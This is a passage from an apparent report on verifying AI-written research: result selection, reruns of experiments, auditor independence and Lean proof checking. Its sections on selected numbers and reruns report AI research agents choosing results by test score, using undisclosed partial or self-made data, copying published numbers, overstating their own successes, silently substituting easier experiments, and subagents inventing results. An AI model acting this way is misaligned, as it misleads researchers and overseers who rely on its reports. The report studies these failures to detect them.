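The study's headline measure adds the two counts together, which gives failure rates of 77% and 7%. The audit found that the other systems usually keep poor records, but the combined figures could suggest that they usually misdescribe their methods. As with the Google audit, the developers were testing their own system against others. Reporting the two counts separately at least lets a reader see how much of their system's advantage comes from record-keeping.

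### Selected numbers

Reporting only the best result can overstate a method's performance even if the number is real and belongs to that method. Suppose a system tries twenty variants that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The best score will be about 81.9% on average, so reporting it alone would overstate the accuracy by nearly two points.

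Luo and colleagues tested whether research systems select results by their test scores. They took five versions of a project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and reran each system's selection step. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices. Both The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory shifted toward versions with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor.

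Neither system trained on the test data. The researchers tested this by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a method that hadn't trained on the test data could score only about 80% or 70%. One of the 20 Agent Laboratory runs scored 71%, slightly above its 70% limit, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. Another run created its own dataset to save time, and neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or self-made data in five runs. These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, but detecting such changes doesn't depend on the model, because a program can compare the size and hash of the data in the logs with those of the supplied dataset.

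More recent agents also select results. *Beyond fabrication* cites InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Epoch AI, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the improvement remained after the researchers corrected for it.

The detection experiment by Luo and colleagues showed that selection is much easier to find with the records. Across all four faults, the model's accuracy was 51% from the paper alone and 74% with the records. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 version of the study in which the accuracies were 53.7% and 81.5%, so even with the records the model was wrong in nearly one case in five.

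### Accurate reports of unsound experiments

Programs find mismatches most reliably when they can compare two recorded values, such as a paper's headline score and the score from a rerun, or the size of a dataset before and after loading. Comparing a method with its code requires a language model, and none of these studies measured how many mismatches the model misses. Even a perfect comparison would not detect a bad experiment that the paper describes accurately.

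Leakage, in which information from the test data influences the method, can occur even when it is fully disclosed. Meng and colleagues also tested ScientistOne on five data-science competitions and let it see its score on the test data up to 16 times, partly to choose its best models, although the official protocol allows one submission. They disclose this and compare it to the feedback that human contestants get from a public leaderboard. But that feedback usually comes from a different part of the test data than the part that decides the medals, so someone who knows these competitions should judge how meaningful the gold medals are.

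A paper can also report an unfair comparison accurately. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 choose four of twenty datasets. It took 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when it could see the best existing score for each dataset, and 18% when it couldn't. A paper may list the chosen datasets correctly, and a program can confirm that the code used them, but a reader has to know the field to recognize that they are easy. The same is true of a weak baseline or a strong one run with poor settings.

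In a confounded comparison, something other than the claimed cause could explain the result. One task in *SciIntegrity-Bench* involved a retailer that set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so sales and advertising would rise together even if the advertising did nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted the problem in a code comment, then ran a standard regression anyway and reported a return of about 1,099%. Rerunning the code would reproduce that number. A model that reads the artifacts might notice the comment, but without it, finding the fault requires understanding how the retailer set its budget.

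The memory system that XCIENTIST designed raised a score for answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% less text per question. But it contained several changes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test some of them in isolation. Even if the paper reports the results accurately, they don't show which change was responsible for the improvement.

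## Independent reruns of the experiments

Logs and code show what happened when the original author, human or machine, ran an experiment, but only a rerun can show whether others would get the same result.

### Four ways to repeat a study

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" for several tasks. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) follows a scheme by Dreber and Johannesson and distinguishes these tasks by what the second researcher reuses.

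| Kind | What stays the same | What a failure can show | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code and data | The released files don't produce the reported number | Mistakes in the code or data, because the rerun repeats them |
| Reimplementation | Data and described method | The description is incomplete, or the result came from something in the original code that the paper doesn't mention | Faults in the data or in the method as described |
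| Robustness test | Data | The conclusion depends on one choice among several reasonable ones | Faults that all the choices share |
| Replication with new data | The claim and a similar method | The claim doesn't hold beyond the original data | Faults in the design that the new study copies |

By itself, a failed rerun shows only that a particular set of files, run on a particular computer, didn't produce the reported number, so the paper's claim could still be true.

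A successful rerun can be just as uninformative. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them are also in the training data. The model answers 95% of those 300 correctly and 70% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 77.5%. A rerun or reimplementation that uses the same files will give about 77.5% again. Removing the duplicates (a robustness test) or writing new questions would lower the figure to about 70%. If an older method that never saw the leaked questions scores 74%, the paper reports a 3.5-point improvement for a method that is about 4 points worse on questions it hasn't seen.

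In Fujimura's evaluation, the reviewing agent reran one draft and regenerated the paper byte for byte, even though its abstract made a misleading claim. The abstract reported an improvement from adding embeddings (numerical representations of the data), but control runs with shuffled embeddings or other random seeds had produced changes just as large.

### Random variation and tolerances

Two correct runs of the same code often give different scores. Training a model uses random numbers, for example to set its starting weights (the adjustable parameters) and to shuffle the data. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, removes much of the variation, but a different chip or software version can still change the result. A checker therefore needs a tolerance, preferably one based on how much the result normally varies.

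Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, describe the measured score as a sum of three parts:

measured score = expected score + systematic shift + random variation

The expected score is the average that faithful runs would give. Repeating an experiment averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove a systematic shift from the expected score, which comes from departing from the specified experiment. In one paper's released code, for example, a bug gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that ran this code got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, compared with the paper's 2.303, and running more random seeds wouldn't have closed the gap. With the labels fixed, the loss was 2.288.

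To set the tolerances, five people ran each experiment on separate servers. The protocol required them to choose any unspecified seeds before they saw a score, and forbade them to repeat a valid run in order to get closer to the published value. A new score counts as compatible if it lies within

mean ± the larger of 3.04 × s and 1% of the mean

where s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The factor of 3.04 gives a range that should contain 95% of new scores if the variation is roughly normal. Suppose the five people get 83.2, 83.9, 84.1, 84.4 and 84.9. The mean is 84.1 and s is 0.63, so any score from 82.2 to 86.0 is compatible. This is almost the same tolerance that the Chain-of-Evidence audit used to verify scores.

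The choice of tolerance can change the results a lot. When Wang and colleagues narrowed the range to one that should contain 80% of new scores, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 67.6% to 47.7%, and that of Claude Opus 5 from 89.2% to 82.0%. Noisy results also get wide ranges. In about a third of the results the team tested, the five human scores spanned more than 10% of the published value. A rerun can easily match such a result, but the match is weak support for a claim that one method beats another by two points.

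### Who counts as independent

An independent rerun should be unlikely to repeat the author's mistakes, and the author's answer shouldn't influence its result. Having a different person run the experiment on a different computer helps with the first requirement. The second is harder to meet because the paper usually includes the answer.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex always recognized this when they had only the replication files. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because they tended to copy the published number. Ten tasks is a small sample, but Kohler and colleagues had the same problem in early versions of their experiment, so they hid the published results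 from the agents.

Independence is also doubtful when the author and the rerunner, or the rerunner and its auditor, are models from the same family. Wang and colleagues had both Codex and Claude audit reruns whose numbers fell within the reference range, to find numbers the agent had copied, altered or computed in the wrong way. When three Claude models reran experiments from the original code, Codex rejected 157 results and Claude rejected 45. The difference was smaller for Gemini's reruns, where Codex rejected 173 and Claude 119. For Claude Opus 5, Codex rejected 43 of 961 matching results and Claude rejected none.

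This looks like leniency toward related models, but Claude may instead have been the less sensitive auditor. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each had raised four false alarms. The human review doesn't compare model families, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

If a paper leaves out a setting, a reimplementation by a model from the same family as the model that wrote the paper may use the same default. The two results will then agree even if that default was a poor choice.

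### How well agents rerun published papers

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is the strictest of the recent tests. It gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it chose one target in advance, the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim, and set a tolerance. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite images. Each agent had one attempt per paper and up to 96 hours on an H100, a chip used to train large models. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from their logs and outputs. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.82.

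The papers fell into three groups according to what their authors had released. For the first group, the agent had code, data and trained weights, so it could often just evaluate the finished model. For the second, it had no weights, so it had to train the model. For the third, it had no code, so it had to implement the method from the paper.

Wang and colleagues used the released code to test newer and stronger models on 36 papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. In the social sciences, Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the original code and data of 54 papers. Kohler and colleagues gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 economics and political-science papers, but not the code or the papers themselves.

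The best-known human baseline is from 2019, when the researcher Edward Raff reported trying to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code.

| Study | Who did the work | Materials | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Paper, code, data, weights | The target number, within tolerance | 14 of 34 papers (41%) |
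| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Paper, code, data | Same | 9 of 33 papers (27%) |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Paper, data | Same | 4 of 33 papers (12%) |
| | Muse Spark 1.2 | Paper, data | Same | 15% of 33 papers |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Paper and released code | Each number within the reference range, from a valid run | 89.2% of 1,029 results |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same | Same | 67.6% of 1,029 results |
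| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Code and data | Every tested result in the paper correct | 78.0% of 54 papers |
| | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Same | Same | 35.8% of 54 papers |
| Kohler and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with OpenCode | Data and description | Same sign as the published coefficient | 91% of coefficients produced |
| | GPT-5.4 with OpenCode | Same | Within 1.96 standard errors of it | Over 80% of coefficients produced |
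| Raff | One researcher | Paper | Successful reimplementation | 162 of 255 papers (63.5%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of RECLAIM to save money, so it doesn't show what the best models can do. It gives clearer evidence about the effect of missing code. DeepSeek's fall from 41% to 12% is unlikely to be due to chance, although its fall from 41% to 27% could be.

The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' own verdicts were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27.

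In the social-science study with code, the gap between the two agents came partly from software setup. Codex often failed because an R package was missing or because the code contained a file path from the author's computer. Claude Code got past every such problem. Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning released code. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively solved the benchmark.

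Without the original code, a rerun depends heavily on the paper's description. One paper in the study by Kohler and colleagues didn't say which number stood for Democrats in the data. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, which was correct. A model traced the largest share of discrepancies to such gaps in the papers, though people who checked 49 of its explanations confirmed only 33. Results also varied between runs of the same agent. When two of the agents repeated the task on 20 papers, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single reimplementation by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a published number.

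### Why the success rates aren't comparable

The studies started from different sets of papers. Apart from the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that had come out identical in three manual runs. Kohler and colleagues used papers that people had already reproduced. Wang and colleagues began with 1,463 results and removed the 434 that their human reproducers couldn't match, mostly because the numbers disagreed or because files or working code were missing. Counting all 434 as failures would lower Opus 5's success rate from 89.2% to about 63%. RECLAIM didn't select papers by whether anyone had reproduced them, so some of its targets may be impossible to reach.

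Success rates are also lower when counted by paper than by individual result. In the social-science study, which had about four results per paper, Claude Code got 93.4% of individual results right. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 76% of papers, close to the actual 78.0%.

The criterion used by Kohler and colleagues is lenient in a different way. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, but the agents used the same sample as the original study. Correct code should therefore give nearly the same coefficient, and a difference of one standard error suggests that the analysis changed. For the measure based on the coefficients' signs, always guessing positive would have been right 68% of the time. Both measures also leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce, about 14% for the best agent. Of the coefficients that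 the strongest models did produce, more than 40% matched the originals exactly after rounding.

Raff's 63.5% is most comparable to the 12% to 15% that agents achieved without code in RECLAIM, but Raff's figure came from a sustained effort on older papers, while the agents had a single unattended attempt at one exact number. The comparison suggests that papers often contain enough information for a patient expert to reproduce the results, but it gives little idea of how far the best current models are behind that expert.

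### Runs that finish without testing the claim

A program can finish without errors and print a plausible number even if the agent has quietly replaced the experiment with an easier one. In *Beyond Execution* (August 2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues looked for such substitutions in 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning work. By their count, 93% of the attempts executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43.3%) were free of the faults they looked for.

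| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 (53.3%) | For DDIM, an image-generation method, the agent tested one of three required configurations and skipped the baseline |
| Silent change of protocol | 6 (20.0%) | For PEGASUS, a text summarizer, the pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
| Core method missing | 5 (16.7%) | A text generator failed to compile, and the agent replaced it with a lookup of exact matches |
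| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 (13.3%) | In a small run, simpler networks beat U-Net, an image-analysis network whose advantage was the claim to test |
| Result saved under the wrong name | 2 (6.7%) | The scores were correct, but the checking program couldn't find them |

Of the 17 runs with at least one fault, 16 left out part of the experiment, and some had several faults. Yu and colleagues attribute the omissions largely to memory and time limits. In RECLAIM, by contrast, agents usually stopped with most of their budget left, so extra computing time would fix only some incomplete runs.

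The counts come from the researchers' own auditing framework, and 30 runs are too few for precise rates. The last row of the table is a formatting problem that doesn't affect the science. But the PEGASUS case shows why comparing final numbers is not enough. Because the model was trained from scratch, the rerun did not repeat the original experiment. A reader who sees only the score will take a low one as a failure to reproduce the original result and a high one as confirmation of it.

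Rerunning experiments at a small scale saves compute. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a paper and asked them to recreate one of its figures in 60 minutes on one-seventh of a graphics chip. The agents could shrink the experiment if they stayed faithful to it, and a model graded the attempts with a rubric. The team's specially trained agent, Faraday, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on most tasks. This is a sensible way to train and compare agents, but a failure under these limits can't refute a paper whose effect appears only at full scale.

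### What a failed rerun means

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at a recent conference. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of them, but judged that 68 of those failures didn't justify a request to the authors. A check can fail because the data is private, for example, or because the full experiment would take longer than the conference allows. Of the 48 tables and figures the agent did reproduce, three still needed a clarification or repair.

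After human review, the organizers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and differences between code and paper. They eventually closed all 20, although some results had still not been fully reproduced. The authors' notes helped the agent decide what counted as a problem. For example, a script that rebuilds a table from saved results can run without errors and without repeating any experiment, so a checker needs to know whether the author promised that it would do more.

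A much larger effort ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, when volunteers used coding agents to test papers from ICML. An automated judge checked the published logbooks, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266 (12%). About half the papers had at least one verified claim, and 23% had at least one claim that a team falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

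Those conflicts show why a single failed attempt should start an inquiry. The organizers rechecked every claimed falsification. Dong and colleagues describe one that they withdrew because the rerunner had compared running times in different units.

Rerunning an experiment can reveal mismatches that the reported results can't show. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), running one paper's code revealed that a setting called temperature had a different value in the code than in the text. Either value might be the intended one, so an author or someone who knows the method would have to determine which is right.

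### Reruns of machine-written papers

Success rates on human-written papers can't be assumed to hold for machine-written ones, which may have better records or worse experiments. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. Its system read 40 papers, chose important experiments, wrote a plan for rerunning each one and carried out the plans it could. Ten papers came from Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers. The other 30 were human-written, ten each from ICML, *Nature Communications* and *Nature Human Behaviour*.

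| Papers | Plans | Plans that ran | Plans that matched | Matches as a share of runs | Matches as a share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science | 86 | 18 | 13 | 72% | 15% |
| ICML | 167 | 132 | 19 | 14% | 11% |

The 72% is a poor estimate of how often AI-written results reproduce, because four-fifths of the plans never started. Restricted data stopped some of them, and others were near-duplicates of plans that were already blocked. The experiments that did start were probably the easier ones. When every plan is counted, the rates for the two groups look similar, and both are low.

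Match rates also varied by type of experiment. Across all 40 papers, plans that required training a model matched in 11.3% of runs, compared with 48.9% for plans that only repeated a statistical test or analysis. ICML papers may simply contain more training. PaperDoctor had a model decide in context whether each difference was acceptable, rather than using a fixed tolerance.

Evidence from other machine-written papers is limited but encouraging about code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two agent-written papers, and its reviewers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents wrote a single script to reproduce all the results, although the files were badly organized. During the work, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught each case. That agent had been explicitly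 told to double-check the others, so the result may not apply to systems without this instruction.

The score checks in the Chain-of-Evidence audit also reran machine-written work, but they used a ready-made scoring program, which is much easier than repeating a training experiment. Another benchmark, MLReplicate, graded 45 manuscripts from six research systems, but Salunkhe and colleagues note that it didn't validate the underlying experiments. An automated review accepted ten manuscripts, and human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

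### What a rerun needs and what it costs

Repeating an experiment exactly requires the code, data, software versions, settings and seeds. A log of the original run also helps to find where a new run departs from it. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of research systems released code, 71% released the prompts they give their models, and 38% released seeds or execution traces. A second coder who checked ten systems agreed with 90% of the labels for released artifacts. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the code runs, and a system's released code may not include the code for every experiment in its papers.

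Human authors often leave out materials and details too. Salunkhe and colleagues used a model to classify 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers. About 33% had released code, data and weights, 44% lacked weights, and 13% lacked code. Only 20 of the 100 papers in their final test included enough information to determine the computing time directly. Earlier practice was worse in some fields. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

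In the ReproBridge study, missing files, software conflicts or bugs blocked 12.7% of the results that people tried to reproduce from public code. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 prepare a repaired version of each paper's code, with installation steps, a launch script for each experiment and a guide to ambiguous settings. With these packages, all four tested models reproduced more than 90% of the results that people had reproduced. Each package cost about $140 in model fees. Savings on later reruns would cover this after 8 to 13 rounds for the three Claude models, but only after about 76 rounds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is much cheaper to run. For a machine-written paper, it would make more sense for the research system to produce the package while it still has the working setup.

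A rerun itself can be cheap by research standards. An attempt in RECLAIM cost $12.21 on average, including computing time, but because most attempts failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. In the ReproBridge tests, model fees for working from the original code were about $11 per paper for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $97 for Opus 5. Those runs could also use eight H100 chips for up to 24 hours, which would add up to $384 at the rate RECLAIM used.

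These costs are of the same order as the $140 cost of producing a paper with The AI Scientist, and well below the $1,120 for FARS. For many experiments, it is therefore affordable to check every such paper once. Checking with five seeds multiplies the computing cost, and an experiment that took thousands of chip-hours may be too expensive to repeat even once. In RECLAIM, the targets with the largest computing budgets were also the hardest. Agents succeeded in one of 48 attempts on them, although they used only 6.2% of the time available.

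### Laboratories and human subjects

A program can't repeat a chemical synthesis or recruit new participants just by downloading a repository. Among the natural-science plans that PaperDoctor couldn't start, 46.2% depended on wet-lab procedures, meaning physical work with chemicals or biological material. If the measurements are available, a program can rerun the analysis, but this tests only the steps after data collection, so errors from a contaminated sample or a badly worded survey question will carry over into every rerun.

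Automated laboratories reduce human labor but still need materials, equipment and time. A-Lab, a robotic system, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny focused on how it had identified them. Other chemists can check the identifications from stored measurements, but they have to make a compound again to find out whether its recipe works.

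For studies of people, the corresponding test is to repeat the experiment with new participants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that large projects of this kind reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A study can fail this test even if its data and code reproduce every number in the paper. A system that simulates participants with a language model can repeat the simulation cheaply, but this tests only how stable the simulation is, and claims about people still have to be tested with human participants.

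## Whether the proofs are correct

A mathematical proof can't be rerun like an experiment, but a program can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language. Correctness is then easier to establish than almost any other property of a machine-written manuscript. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem the program checked is the one in the paper.

### How a proof checker works

The best-known proof checker is Lean, which is also a programming language. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) traces this dual use to Curry and Howard, who first identified a correspondence between proofs and programs. In Lean, a statement is a type (a description of a kind of object), and a proof is an object of that type. To prove that the square of an even number is even, an author writes a function that takes a number n and evidence that n is even, meaning a number k such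 that n = 2k. The function returns the same kind of evidence for n², which is the number 2k², because (2k)² = 2 × 2k².

A small program called the kernel checks that each part of the proof has the right type. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and it checks every line equally strictly, however long the proof is. Search programs and language models can propose steps by any method, including guessing, because the kernel rejects the wrong ones. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel but not the author, and they can recheck a proof with a second kernel that other people wrote.

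Lean's kernel could still contain a bug. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch expects people to find and fix some bugs in Lean. He considers it a more important problem that an author, human or machine, can translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a proof of something else.

### What someone still has to read

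Statement fidelity means that the formal theorem has the same meaning as the paper's theorem. To establish this, a reader can skip nearly all of a formal proof but must read these four parts.

| Part | How it can mislead | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | It has an extra condition, or a weaker conclusion than the paper's | Someone who knows the subject reads it |
| The definitions it uses | A familiar word, such as "circuit", has an unusual meaning | The same reader follows each definition back to standard ones |
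| Added axioms | The author has assumed a hard step instead of proving it | Lean prints a list of the axioms behind any theorem |
| Unfinished steps | The keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof | Lean gives a warning, and "sorry" also shows up in the list of axioms |

A program can check the last two rows. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so a script can flag any theorem that depends on another axiom. A person needs to check the first two rows, because a formal statement can be true but misleading.

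Subtraction gives a simple example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a model wants to state a fact about numbers smaller than 5 and writes the condition as n − 5 < 0:

`theorem small_case (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n = 100`

In ordinary arithmetic, this means that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all equal to 100. In Lean, n − 5 is 0 for each of those numbers and is never negative for any natural number, so no n meets the condition. A claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so the kernel accepts a one-line proof. The same proof would work for any conclusion, even a famous open problem. Writing the condition as n < 5, or treating n as an integer in Lean, makes the theorem false, and the kernel will then accept no proof of it.

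A theorem's conclusion can also be trivially true because of how its terms are defined. The claim that n² − 4n ≥ 0 for every natural number n is false in ordinary arithmetic, where n = 2 gives −4. Lean accepts it because its subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the ordinary result would be negative. Similarly, 7/2 is 3 in Lean's natural numbers, and 1/0 is 0 even in its real numbers. Experienced users would catch these examples at once, but the same kind of mistake is much harder to see in a theorem that rests on twenty new definitions.

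The author can test new definitions by proving some easy facts about them. If the theorem has conditions, the author can prove in Lean that at least one object meets all of them, which rules out the possibility that the theorem holds only because nothing does. If a definition is meant to capture a known concept, the author can prove that it has a few of the concept's known properties. These tests catch crude mistakes and need little expert time, but they don't guarantee that the formal statement matches the intended one.

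### Measuring statement fidelity

*LeanSide* (2026) separates two tasks that people often call autoformalization. In the first, a model translates only the statement of a theorem into Lean. In the second, it translates the whole proof, and the translation is faithful if it preserves the content and organization of the original reasoning.

The fact that code compiles is no evidence that its statement is faithful, since the theorem about n = 100 also compiles. A better test is to prove in Lean that the model's statement and one written by an expert imply each other. But any two theorems logically imply each other, because both follow from the axioms. The test therefore has to limit the proof to short, simple steps, and it may then reject two statements that mean the same thing but are worded very differently.

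Benchmarks are also a poor guide to research papers because, according to *LeanSide*, most of them assume polished, textbook-style input. A textbook exercise usually needs only concepts already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but a research theorem may need many new definitions, each of which can be wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in general. They show that this problem is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no algorithm can do. Their result concerns methods that must work on every possible text, so it doesn't rule out an expert deciding what a particular statement means.

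### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Even if the formal statement matches the paper's, the checked argument may differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model was asked to write this argument in Lean, but it found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

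They found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. The paper also bounds a pressure term by one quantity, while the Lean code uses two quantities and reaches the bound by a different argument.

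These differences don't put the main theorem in doubt. A lemma that needs one more derivative is weaker than the paper's version, but the kernel checked the full Lean proof and the weaker lemma was enough. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They argue that the written proof still needs ordinary review, though they don't claim it is wrong. This matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, since the kernel may never have checked the lemma as written.

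### Who checked the results of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal model produced the results, using on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI had formalized many of the proofs in Lean and said it would add more later.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The work needed for this check varies a lot. One theorem, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page paper but a nine-line formal statement. The statement uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error in it.

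The other results depended on the written arguments. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for research mathematics.

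Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found so far, and few people had read the papers closely. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote on October 7 that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. An error in one paper could also invalidate another. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

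In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. The theorem is about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute a polynomial. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger matrices have many more products, but the permanent still differs only in having no minus signs. The determinant has circuits (schemes of additions and multiplications) whose size grows as a polynomial in n, the number of rows. The new proofs show that no circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent.

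Anthropic published its paper on VP ≠ VNP first, on November 23. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. According to the repository, no human mathematician had checked the proof. OpenAI's paper followed less than four hours later with 440,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, notes that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

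Lean's kernel verified both formal proofs before any outsider had read them. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies them to a standard well above what journals normally require. He expected critics to object to small differences between the Lean code and the text.

Readers still had to check the theorem's statement, and the choice of number system shows why this needs care. In number systems of characteristic 2, a number and its negative are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The bound on the permanent must therefore exclude those systems, but the title of Anthropic's paper states VP ≠ VNP "over every field". A proof has to use a different polynomial to cover them. A formal theorem about the permanent over the real numbers alone would be true, and the kernel would accept it, but it would cover less than the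 title states.

In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, and the paper constructs an operator that doesn't. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and that a formal version passed proof checkers.

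### Proofs in ordinary prose

Unless a proof is formalized, a person or a machine has to grade it, and both make mistakes. First Proof, a February 2026 exercise, showed this for research mathematics. Eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own work and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI at first thought its model's answer to the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia had solved six of the ten questions according to most of the experts it consulted, though they disagreed about one of the six.

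Early tests of model graders found them far too generous. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people and two models grade AI answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models gave up to 20 times as many points as the people. Later that year, the same group's *Open Proof Corpus* found much better results on a larger set of proofs. The best model's verdicts were right about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for a human judge. Both tests used models that are now old, and contest problems have short solutions that many people can grade.

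As with fabricated references, the base rate of correct proofs matters as much as the grader's accuracy. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems. If it had written one proof for each problem, and a grader accepted 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong.
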